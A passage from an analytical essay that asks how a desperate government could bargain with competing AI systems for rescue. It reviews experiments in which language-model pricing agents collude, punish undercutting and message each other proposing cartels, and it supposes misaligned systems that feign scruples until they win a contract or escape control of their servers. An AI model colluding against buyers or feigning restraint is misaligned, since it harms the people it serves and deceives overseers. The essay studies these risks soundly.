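These theorems make it harder to dismiss algorithmic collusion as a quirk of one simulation. But a folk theorem allows both competitive and collusive outcomes, so a principal can't use it to predict which will occur. It is also of little use for a single rescue, where the rescuers have no earlier contests to remember and no future profits to wait for.

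A result in *Learning to Charge More* is more relevant to a single contest. The paper gives conditions under which Q-learning sellers keep charging high prices, and a minimum probability that such prices emerge. Once the programs stop experimenting, their prices are fixed. A system that had stopped learning before a crisis could enter it with a fixed demand, although its new rival might make a different one.

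### How the auction rules affect learning bidders

A principal may be able to choose the rules under which rescuers compete. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, let Q-learning programs bid against each other repeatedly in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder pays its own bid, and in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. The programs learned to bid less than the item was worth to them in first-price auctions, but not in second-price auctions.

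In a first-price auction, a bidder wants to win by as little as possible. After experimenting, each program gains by bidding one step above the other, which makes it easier for them to settle on low bids again. In a second-price auction, the winner doesn't save anything by bidding only slightly more than its rival.

Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that first-price auctions became more competitive when bidders learned afterwards the lowest bid that would have won. Google introduced this feedback when it switched to first-price auctions for online advertising. It probably helps for the same reason as the learning method of Asker and colleagues, since a losing bidder can work out what a different bid would have earned.

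In a contest between rescuers, the lowest demand wins. The principal concedes the winner's demand under a first-price rule and the loser's demand under a second-price rule. If A demands 10 and B demands 55, A wins and receives 10 under the first-price rule or 55 under the second-price rule. The principal concedes 45 more under the second-price rule, but that rule lets A demand its true cost without giving up any profit. If B also learned to demand its true cost, the concession would be 10.

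The second-price rule also requires A to trust that the principal will concede 55 after A has offered to work for 10, and that B's reported demand is real. A desperate government might be tempted to tell A that B had demanded only 11.

Feedback conflicts with Stigler's advice to keep terms secret. Publishing the winning demand helps a simple learner discover that it should have asked for less, but it also helps a patient colluder catch a rival that undercut it. With only one rescue, neither can use the information in time. A government could instead hold practice contests in peacetime and publish the results, so that systems that had never considered undercutting could learn to do it. It should change the pairings often, or the same two systems might learn to collude.

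### Petrol stations in Germany

Algorithmic pricing became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, according to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023). Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied what happened to the stations' profit margins. They didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from abrupt shifts in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to rivals.

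According to Keppo and colleagues' summary, margins rose only when all the local competitors had adopted the software. If the software had only helped stations understand their customers, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. This suggests that the software weakened competition between the stations that used it, but it doesn't show whether those stations were punishing each other or had failed to learn to undercut.

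Petrol stations face the same few rivals every day for years, so their software has time to learn about particular competitors, whereas rescuers may never have competed with each other before. The result still suggests that a principal would benefit if at least one rescuer used a different method from the others to set its terms. A system whose developer decided the terms itself might be the equivalent of the petrol station that hadn't adopted the software.

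### One adviser for several rivals

Competitors can coordinate without learning about each other if they all take advice from the same source. RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued it in 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave the company private data on their rents and that its software used the data to recommend rents to all of them. Keppo and colleagues describe the case as targeting information-sharing that makes coordination easier. RealPage announced a settlement with the department in 2025, but the settlement doesn't prove that the software raised rents.

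Two rescuers might similarly use the same consultants, or ask the same AI model how much a desperate government would concede. The adviser could advise both to demand 100, and this could work the first time the rescuers competed. If the adviser received a tenth of the winner's profit, it would earn 9 if both demanded 100 and nothing if both demanded 10, whichever client won.

Each rescuer would still gain by ignoring the advice and demanding 99. The arrangement is therefore stable only if the rescuers have handed the decision to the adviser or never consider departing from its advice. A principal could ask each bidder to name anyone who helped set its terms. But if the only two rescuers shared an adviser, excluding either would leave the principal with a single seller. The principal would probably do better to keep both and make each a direct counteroffer.

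### What a rescuer might bring to its only contest

A rescuer's training could matter more than its incentives in the crisis itself. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, programs that ignored the future or had no memory learned to price roughly competitively, and a system trained only for one-off contests might do the same. But in an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), which Calvano and colleagues discuss, sellers with no memory or foresight restricted their output even more than other sellers did, which raised prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) also describes programs that reached high prices with too little memory to make threats, because their ability to explore was limited. Training a system only for one-off contests therefore doesn't guarantee low demands.

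A rescue also involves far more possible demands than 15 prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave programs a finer choice of prices without giving them more time to learn. Prices were 64% of the way to the monopoly level with 15 options, but only 23% of the way with 200. Calvano and colleagues found a smaller effect, with a profit gain of 70% at 100 options. If rescuers can ask for different mixtures of computing power, legal status and weapons, they will probably find it harder to settle on the same high demand by accident. They still might if one demand stood out, such as everything the principal had.

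A government considering hiring two systems could test them for such habits before a crisis. It could train or observe them in repeated contests, then give them a single contest with a much larger prize and an unfamiliar rival. Demands close to 100 would suggest that the systems had carried over a habit from the repeated contests. The government should use several rivals, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's programs behaved so differently with strangers that a test with one familiar partner could be badly misleading.

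## What language-model agents do when they set prices against each other

Unlike a Q-learning program, a language model has already learned about price wars and cartels from its training text, so it might keep prices high the first time it meets a rival. This prior knowledge makes it a better stand-in for a future rescuer.

### Two agents and two prompts

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models into the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. In the main experiment, two agents based on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, each set the price for one company over 300 periods. In each period, an agent received its cost, its own recent sales and profits, both companies' recent prices, and the plans it had written in the previous period. It had to work out how sales depended on prices. The agents could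 not message each other, and nothing in their prompts indicated that the other company also used AI.

Both versions of the prompt made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. The first also told the agent to avoid actions that undermine profitability. The second suggested risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually means selling more. Neither mentioned collusion or retaliation.

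Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level of about 1.47. With the second prompt, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, roughly halfway to the monopoly price of 1.92. With the first, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to a monopolist's. The agents with the first prompt knew about undercutting. When Fish and colleagues asked them whether a price lower than the competitor's typically sells more, they answered yes all 20 times.

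If rescuers earned the same share of the monopoly profit as the agents with the second prompt, the concession in the running example would be about 60, compared with close to 100 under the first prompt. A developer might therefore raise the concession with one sentence in the prompt that looks harmless to a regulator.

But a developer also has a reason to choose the more aggressive wording. When Fish and colleagues gave each company a different prompt, both agents still charged more than the competitive price, but the one with the more aggressive prompt charged less and earned more. That advantage would be larger in a rescue, where the agent that demands less wins everything.

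Fish and colleagues still found high prices when they repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, using the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, and profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, which corresponds to a concession of 48. In a separate test with GPT-4, they made one company's product better than the other's. Both companies still charged more than they would have under competition, so a quality advantage did not by itself stop the collusion.

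### Plans to avoid a price war

The agents' written plans offer a possible explanation. Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences in them that mentioned a price war, and 221 of these, judging by their wording, were about avoiding one. Such sentences were more common with the first prompt, which also led to the higher prices.

To test whether the plans affected the prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of the finished runs. They replaced an agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, then let the agent choose its price again. On average, it charged about 0.04 more than it had originally. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount.

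The plans therefore influence prices, but the effect is small compared with the gap of about 0.22 between the competitive price and the average price with the second prompt. Price-war avoidance might explain more of the gap than the test suggests, because the test measured only one period and small increases could build up. The agents might also have charged high prices for other reasons and mentioned price wars in their explanations.

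Asking a model about its intentions is even less informative. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether using its help to set prices would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no. A principal might get the same answer from its rescuers.

### Contests with a single winner

A rescue has only one winner, so an auction is a closer comparison than the simulated market. Fish and colleagues also had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid against each other in repeated first-price auctions for an item worth the same to both. Under full competition, both would bid roughly the full value and earn almost nothing.

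Again there were two prompts, one reminding the agents that lower bids mean lower payments and the other that higher bids win more often. Each agent earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value with the first prompt and 0.6% with the second. If rescuers kept the same share of the surplus, the principal would concede about 31 in the first case and 11 in the second. Both figures are much lower than those from the pricing market.

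The auctions may somewhat overstate how strongly the agents compete. After each auction, the agents learned the lowest bid that would have won, and the same feedback made Q-learning bidders more competitive in Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiments. The evidence is also limited to 12 runs with each prompt.

These agents bid against each other for hundreds of rounds, but a rescue may happen only once. Keppo and colleagues ran a one-round contest as a preliminary check on their agents, which used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They gave two sellers the formula for demand and told each to maximise its own profit. In 50 trials, one seller set a price within 5% of the competitive price 46 times and the other did so 42 times.

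This experiment is the closest to a single rescue with no later contest, and the agents competed. But the prompt resembled a textbook exercise and included every number they needed. A rescuer would have to estimate what its rival could offer and how badly the principal needed help.

Opening prices were much more erratic in the repeated experiments, where agents didn't have the formula. In one example from Fish and colleagues, one agent opened at 1.50 and the other at 2.76. In a run described by Keppo and colleagues, the opening prices were 1.80 and 5.00. A buyer that took the lower offer would have paid close to the competitive price in the first case, and a price almost three-quarters of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price in the second. Two examples can't show what is typical, but they do show how much a principal might gain from getting a second offer.

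### Which differences between agents lower the price

Rescuers from different developers would differ more than two copies of GPT-4 do. Keppo and colleagues tested several kinds of difference between agents in the same simulated market, with ten runs of up to 1,000 periods for each. A run ended early if the prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive periods. The prompt gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted agents a factor of 0.

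The last column of the results table converts the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices into a concession between 10 and 100, using the demand formula for the relevant number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Reported rise above 1.47 | Periods until prices settled | Equivalent concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | About 0% | 159 | 10 |
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 195 | 75 |
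| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 141 | 39 |
| Two patient agents, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 | 31 |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 458 | 70 |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that had stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% | Never | 17 |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that was still learning | 1.58 | 8% | Never | 32 |
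| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% | 208 | 100 |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% | 542 | 47 |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% | Never | 33 |

In runs where prices never settled, the figure is the average of the lowest price in the final period. Buyers in those runs could also face higher prices.

Two patient agents reached a high price in about 200 periods, while Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands. Hiding one agent's prices from the other removed most of the price increase. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at about 1.60. The other agent tried charging more, got no response, and then undercut it at 1.55. This supports Stigler's advice to keep terms secret.

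Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference to the price. The larger model mostly held its price steady, and the smaller one experimented for a long time before following it. Both came from the same family, so the test doesn't show what would happen between rivals with different training. A Q-learning program was much more disruptive because it kept changing its price despite the language model's attempts to hold steady. A principal would therefore gain more from a rescuer that sets its terms by a different method than from a weaker version of the same system.

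High prices were harder to disrupt with a more capable model. Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each five times. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. The markup was still 36% when one agent was short-sighted, and 42% when one couldn't see its rival's prices. Secrecy and unequal patience might therefore help a principal less as the rescuers become more capable.

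Two GPT-5-mini agents instructed to ignore the future charged 29% less than the competitive price, barely above cost. By the demand formula, each earned about a tenth of what it would have earned at the competitive price. An agent that calculated its best immediate profit, as theory assumes, would have charged more. The instruction seems to have led the agents to price aggressively instead of making that calculation.

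Less explicit instructions can leave prices unchanged. The second prompt used by Fish and colleagues made long-run profit the top priority. They then rewrote that goal, telling the agent to maximise profit over many periods but always to prefer profit received sooner. The average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. Similarly, a rescuer told that it faces a one-time contest might not act as if it does.

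### Three, four and five sellers

Keppo and colleagues compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as the number of sellers grows. Their demand formula gives about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Compared with those prices, three language-model agents overcharged by 46%, four by 23% and even five by at least 15%.

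Trios of agents charged more than pairs did, although more competitors are usually expected to lower prices. The trios' average price was 2.00, exactly what a monopolist selling all three products would charge. They may have found the most profitable price together, or they may have just settled on a round number. Rescuers that didn't know exactly how much the principal would concede could also settle on a round number, such as half of the country's computing power.

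Adding a fourth and fifth seller helped buyers considerably. Four agents took more than twice as long as three to settle, and five never did. Disagreement among sellers would help a principal even more than it helped these buyers, because a principal needs only one low demand.

### Sellers that choose quantities

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, studied companies that decide how much to produce instead of what to charge, so the market price depends on their total output. Each company could also invest part of its profit to reduce its costs. Agents based on language models, including GPT-4, had to learn how the market worked from its results.

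The agents made close to the best choices when they played against simple programs that maximised their own profit. When the agents played against each other, they produced less than they would have in competition, and prices rose. The highest prices were double the competitive level (200% of it) according to the paper's introduction, but up to triple (200% above it) according to the abstract.

In markets with several companies, medium-sized and large companies held back output, while small ones produced about as much as they would have under competition, or more. This helps explain why the number of sellers might matter less here than in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, where all sellers were the same size and any of them could immediately take customers from the others by cutting its price. In the quantity market, a few large companies can keep the price high even if many small ones don't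 cooperate. Expanding is also less tempting than undercutting, because an extra unit of output lowers the price the company gets for everything else it sells.

A contest for one principal is closer to the pricing version. The quantity version better describes developers deciding, before any crisis, how much computing power to hold in reserve. If the largest developers all held little, several desperate states would later have to bid against each other for it, even if every developer were always willing to undercut its rivals.

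Deshpande and Jacobson returned prices to the competitive level by making only the few largest companies choose whatever output was most profitable given the others' behaviour. A government that wanted enough emergency capacity could likewise concentrate on the largest developers.

### Testing whether rivals would punish undercutting

Fish and colleagues looked for signs that agents punish a rival for undercutting them, which can't be inferred from high prices alone. They compared each agent's price with its rival's price in the previous period. When the rival's price had been lower by 1, the agent's price was lower by about 0.10 with the first prompt and about 0.02 with the second. The researchers interpreted this as consistent with rewards and punishments.

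Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, object that prices also move together when companies are only maximising their current profit. In this market, such a company would follow a price cut by between 0.29 and 0.44 of its size. Fish and colleagues' estimates are lower than that, although they come from a different kind of calculation. To measure punishment directly, Tran and Yu designed an audit:

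1. Save the state of a running market, including every agent's history and notes.
2. Make a copy of the market and force one agent in the copy to undercut for a single period, for example by 10%.
3. Let both versions continue with the same random numbers, so that they differ as little as possible apart from the price cut.
4. Compare the rival's next price in the two versions.
5. Calculate whether the agent that undercut its rival earned more or less over the following periods.

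Suppose both agents charge 1.81 and the audit forces one of them down to 1.63. If the other also drops to 1.63 in the next period, it has matched the cut in full. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment only if it is larger than a profit-maximising company's would be and undercutting is unprofitable. They tested the audit on agents instructed to punish, and it identified them.

Of nine language models that set prices from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2, with the same set-up as in Fish and colleagues' experiment, punished a rival's price cut. On average, it matched the full cut, but prices looked like a cartel's in only two of its eight sessions.

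Most of the other models seemed to follow fixed rules. One sign was their reaction to a change of currency. Multiplying every price and cost by ten leaves the most profitable strategy the same in relative terms, but Qwen3-8B, a small open model, went from charging far above the monopoly price to just below it. A rescuer with this habit might demand a familiar-looking number of data centres, whatever the rescue was worth.

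GPT-5.2, the exception, may matter more than the other models because it is far more capable than Qwen3-8B, and a system able to win a war would be more capable still. Eight sessions with one model are too few to show that punishment becomes more common as models improve, but they make it unsafe to assume that future rescuers will be as passive as most of the models in the audit.

### What training against a rival teaches

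Tran and Yu also trained very small language models by reinforcement learning, rewarding actions that led to higher profit. What the models learned depended on the rival. The table shows what the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned in the pricing market.

| Rival during training | What the model learned | Price against a copy of itself | Whether it punished undercutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Add about half a unit to its cost and ignore the rival | About competitive | No |
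| A program that copied the model's last price | Keep its own price high | About monopoly | No |
| A program that undercut it | Match the rival's cuts | About monopoly in the successful runs | Yes, in four of nine training runs |

The second and third models earned the same profit when each was paired with a copy of itself. A principal that saw only their demands couldn't tell them apart. But if two copies of the second model were paired, each would be avoiding a punishment that the other wouldn't carry out.

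Even the third model punished undercutting only weakly. A rival still gained from price cuts of up to 5%, though it lost money on cuts of 20%. The model never learned to start the kind of costly price war that would have stopped its training rival from undercutting, because it rarely tried one. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, models did learn to use them, but in three of four runs they did so mostly in situations like those where the training had forced them.

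These models were tiny, and a larger one might explore more widely or work out the value of a price war without trying it. Still, the results give a principal reason to ask a developer what kinds of rivals its system was trained against. A system trained only against opponents that retaliate might hold out for a high concession even when no rival could retaliate.

### Why an unenforced demand is easier to break

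Suppose two rescuers compete for an equally valuable rescue every year, with a discount factor of 0.9, and both demand 100. Each expects a profit of 45 a year, worth 450 in total after discounting. If one undercuts and the other responds with a permanent price war, the undercutter earns at most 90 now and nothing later. To persuade a rescuer to undercut, the principal would have to pay it at least another 360, which is far more than the rescue is worth.

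If the other rescuer wouldn't respond, the principal could offer one of them the contract for 60. That rescuer would earn 50 instead of the 45 it expected. The principal would save 40 and wouldn't have to compensate the rescuer for later losses, because there would be no retaliation. The principal could offer even less once the rescuer realised that its competitor might get the same proposal.

A rescuer may not know, however, that the threat is empty. An audit like Tran and Yu's could show this before a crisis, but it requires copies of both systems and their histories. Developers might give those to a government, but an AI system that controlled its own servers probably would not.

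### When the agents can send messages

The agents in the pricing experiments could signal to each other only through their prices. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes simulated auctions in which agents could also message each other. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds. The experimenters prompted each agent to maximise its profit and explained how to send messages, but they didn't suggest what to write and allowed agents to stay silent.

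Models from several developers used the chat to propose minimum prices or to take turns at winning. One GPT-4o seller wrote to another, "This round: you set 71, I set 70 → I win." The other seller was to win the next round. OpenAI's o3 read the records and scored the illegality of each agent's conduct out of 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, both made by xAI. It was 39% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

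The post is good evidence that language models will readily propose a cartel if they can talk to each other. It is weaker evidence of how much they gain from one, because it reports scores instead of comparing prices with and without the chat. The model that gave the scores, o3, was also one of the 13 models in the experiment. The prompt described each agent as an execution algorithm and assigned risk checks to another system, which might have made the agents less likely to consider the law.

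Taking turns requires further rounds. In a single rescue, a system that stepped aside would get nothing unless the winner later shared the concession.

Some sellers also made deals with buyers against other sellers. In games where sellers couldn't write to each other, a Claude Opus 4 seller agreed with one buyer that it would ask for 40 and the buyer would bid 64. They traded at the midpoint of 52 and repeated the arrangement six times. These models coordinated with whoever could help them make money and did not seem to favor other sellers. A principal could use this by privately making one rescuer a definite offer.

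### Instructions that another model improves

People wrote the prompts in most of these experiments, but developers can also have one language model rewrite another's instructions to get better results. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested this with two sellers in a similar market. After each round of simulations, another model read the records and revised a page of general advice that both sellers shared. Tian forbade that model to pass secrets through the advice.

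After three revisions, the sellers' prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its share of the monopoly profit, but their combined profit did not change significantly. The advice included keeping a stable discount from the other seller's price and avoiding ties, and the sellers also behaved this way in new markets with different demand.

A buyer would therefore have been no worse off on average, though steadier collusion might be harder to break. The behaviour also carried over to unfamiliar markets, which is more worrying for a principal because a rescuer would be entering one. But both sellers received the same advice, and the model that wrote it was given both sellers' results. Rival developers would normally improve their instructions separately, each looking for advice that made its own system win, and that could favour undercutting.

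### Warnings, penalties and an extra seller

Several of these experiments also tested ways to bring prices down. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) first repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. The first prompt again led to higher prices than the second, but both led to much less collusion than they had with GPT-4. With the first prompt, 76% of the runs ended above the competitive price and only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was below the competitive price. The prompt's wording therefore affects prices beyond OpenAI's models, but how high prices go depends heavily on the model.

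Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but left them above the competitive level. A penalty based on the damages a cartel could expect to pay brought the first prompt's prices close to the competitive level and left no significant difference between the two prompts. Adding a random seller had the strongest effect, and prices under both prompts fell below the competitive level for a market with the extra seller.

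Keppo and colleagues had far more success with a simple instruction to avoid collusion. Their patient GPT-5-mini agents went from charging 57% above the competitive price to charging 29% below it. But a principal normally can't write its rescuers' prompts. It could ask the developers to include such an instruction, though they would have little reason to agree, and Keppo and colleagues note that checking compliance seems impractical at present.

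The penalty works because it grows with the overcharge. Garra took the idea from a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which fixed fines don't affect a cartel's long-run price but damages do. A court that later recovered part of an excessive concession would have a similar effect on a developer, but not on an AI system beyond the court's reach.

Adding a seller is the most promising remedy for a rescue, and Calvano and colleagues likewise found that random entry disrupts Q-learning programs. However, the newcomer in Garra's experiment actually took sales from the others, so a principal would need another system that could carry out the rescue, because established rescuers could ignore a bidder they knew was bluffing.

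### Buyers who can't walk away

None of these experiments includes a buyer facing ruin. In the market that Calvano, Fish, Keppo and their colleagues used, a formula determines how many customers buy from each company and how many buy nothing. With two companies, about 6% of customers buy nothing at the competitive price and about 27% at the monopoly price. This loss of customers limits how much the companies can gain even from perfect collusion.

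If customers were so desperate that none could walk away, the competitive price under this formula would rise only from 1.47 to 1.50, because they could still choose the other company. But two colluding companies could raise their prices together without losing any customers, so the monopoly price would be limited only by what customers were able to pay.

The experiments by Fish and colleagues can't show how language models would treat a desperate principal. The models might learn to collude more because there is more to gain, or undercut each other more because winning is worth more. The researchers could test this by changing the value their formula assigns to buying nothing. A better test would also tell the agents why the buyer needed help and allow only one of them to win.

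Some models might show restraint. When Fish and colleagues were choosing a model for their experiments, they asked Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, to set prices for a company without competitors. It refused in two of three runs, once on the grounds that its advice could "take advantage of consumers". An AI system with similar scruples might not demand everything from a government that needed its help to avoid defeat, even if it had no rival, but a misaligned system could feign those scruples until it had won the contract.

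## How many independent rescuers there are

In the pricing experiments, buyers had a fixed number of sellers, and every seller would serve anyone. A real principal would first have to find out which systems could save it and whether it could get them. The number of companies that build AI overestimates the number of independent rescuers, because some companies are too far behind, some wouldn't sell to this principal, and some have systems so similar that a second offer adds little.

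### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2026 it measured how long each leading model had stayed in first place. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

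However, these figures are for individual models, and a model can lose first place to another from the same developer. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months without a break.

How much the principal must concede depends on the best system's lead, because that system can demand its rival's cost plus the difference in value between the two rescues. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about six points lower, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released seven months apart.

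The leader has changed since then. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another general index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The order also depends on the task. The table gives scores from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Claude's scores are for Fable 5.2, except in scientific research, where they are for Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

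| Task | Claude | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Business workflows | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Scientific research | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| Controlling a simulated robot | 64.9% | 29.8% | Not given |

A principal might have had three serious bidders for software or planning but only one for robots, since Claude's robotics score was more than double GPT-6 Astra's. None of these tests measures the ability to win a war, so they are a rough guide at best.

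### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, so that anyone with enough computing power can run the models. Once a state has downloaded such an open-weight model, the developer can't take it back or demand a concession from the state.

An open-weight model therefore limits what the principal must concede, even if every other rescuer colludes. If the model could provide a rescue worth 40 at a running cost of 10, the principal could keep 30 without making a deal with anyone. The best system could then demand at most 70. The open-weight model might still be misaligned and gain a foothold, but the state could at least test it first on its own servers.

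The value of this fallback depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by taking the best open model available and finding the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, up from three months in an earlier analysis of 2023 to October 2025.

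Others have since made similar estimates. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit that makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models. The engineer Sebastian Raschka keeps a running comparison, described in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

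| Measure | Source | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 if the open model must score strictly higher |
| Length of tasks completed, data to September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | 4.4 months |
| General index on the day of release, to December 2026 | Raschka, in HeadTopics | 2 to 6 months |
| Short hacking tasks, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 5 months |
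| Simulated attack on a company network, mid-2026 | AISI | Almost 7 months for the best open model |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | About 7 months |

An open model's lag looks smaller on the day of its release than it does later. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model in Raschka's comparison, so the same match implied a lag of 93 days. By then, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368 points to Kimi's 337.

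Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve public scores. Leading developers also don't always release their best models. A principal that wanted an unreleased model would have to negotiate with its developer and couldn't look up how good the model was.

### Why a few months can matter more in a war

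In ordinary use, a model often only has to be good enough. The analyst firm RedMonk argues that closed models became far more useful in November 2025 and that open models reached that level between April and July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. A hospital that uses AI to plan its rotas loses little by using a slightly older model, and it could also wait a few months for a better one.

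A government under attack can't wait, and its system has to cope with whatever the enemy is using. Suppose the best system can find 40 serious flaws in the government's networks, and an open model can find 30 of them. In a peacetime inspection, the open model might be worth 75 if the best system were worth 100, and the best system could then demand at most 35. In a war against an enemy with the best system, relying on the open model would leave ten flaws open, and the enemy might need only one. If the open model were then worth 20, the best system could demand 90.

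Evidence on hacking suggests this concern is realistic. AISI found that open models' lag behind closed ones had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. But AISI warned that these results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

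In a later test, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but far behind the leading American models, as The Decoder reported. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when it came out. A government that judged its fallback by a general index could therefore badly overestimate its defences.

The tests may also exaggerate how much a lead would help in battle. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the enemy would still need time to turn better AI into better weapons. If most of the fighting depended on artillery and supplies, a model four months behind the best might be almost as useful. The lag would also matter less if the enemy's own system were out of date.

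### Who would be allowed to buy

A capable system isn't a rival bidder if its developer won't let the principal use it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work have to apply. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing, and that OpenAI likewise limited it to approved security customers.

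These restrictions have already kept some AI models from helping an organisation in trouble. When Hugging Face came under cyberattack, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then used GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, according to @IT's report on RedMonk's analysis. The safeguards refused automatically, so the closed models' developers weren't holding out for better terms. Hugging Face still got help because it could use GLM without anyone's approval.

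A government would probably have more success than a company in getting a developer to lift such restrictions, but approval could come too late in an emergency. The government could therefore apply in peacetime, as part of the preparations described earlier. Its standby contract would also need to cover the possibility that the developer pauses an approved system after a safety incident.

Governments can exclude other systems for political reasons. RedMonk found that nearly all of the largest and most capable open models came from China. In late July 2026, the White House accused Chinese companies of illicitly training models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. It hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. In response, 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, quickly signed a letter against restricting open models.

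A ban like that might not stop a government from using a Chinese model in an emergency, but it would discourage the companies that maintain the government's networks from learning how to use one. A state hostile to the United States could download Chinese models but might not be able to buy from any American developer. Even in a market with many sellers, each of these states might have only one or two it could turn to.

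Future models may also be harder to get. RedMonk found that developers were waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. Moonshot, a Chinese company, tightened the licence for its Kimi models between K2 and K3. A desperate government might ignore a licence, but it couldn't use unpublished weights.

### Enough computers to run the rescue

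A state that can download a model may not be able to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for it lists at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. On the general index Mozilla used, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader, the best one that fits on a single server was about 10 points behind, and the best one that fits on a single chip was about 23 behind. A poor state's fallback is therefore often worse than the three-point gap suggests.

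Such a state could rent servers abroad, but then it would have to bargain with their owner. If ten developers offered good models but all the models ran in two companies' data centres, those two companies could charge for most of the value of a rescue. The enemy might also cut the cables to the data centres or threaten the country that hosted them.

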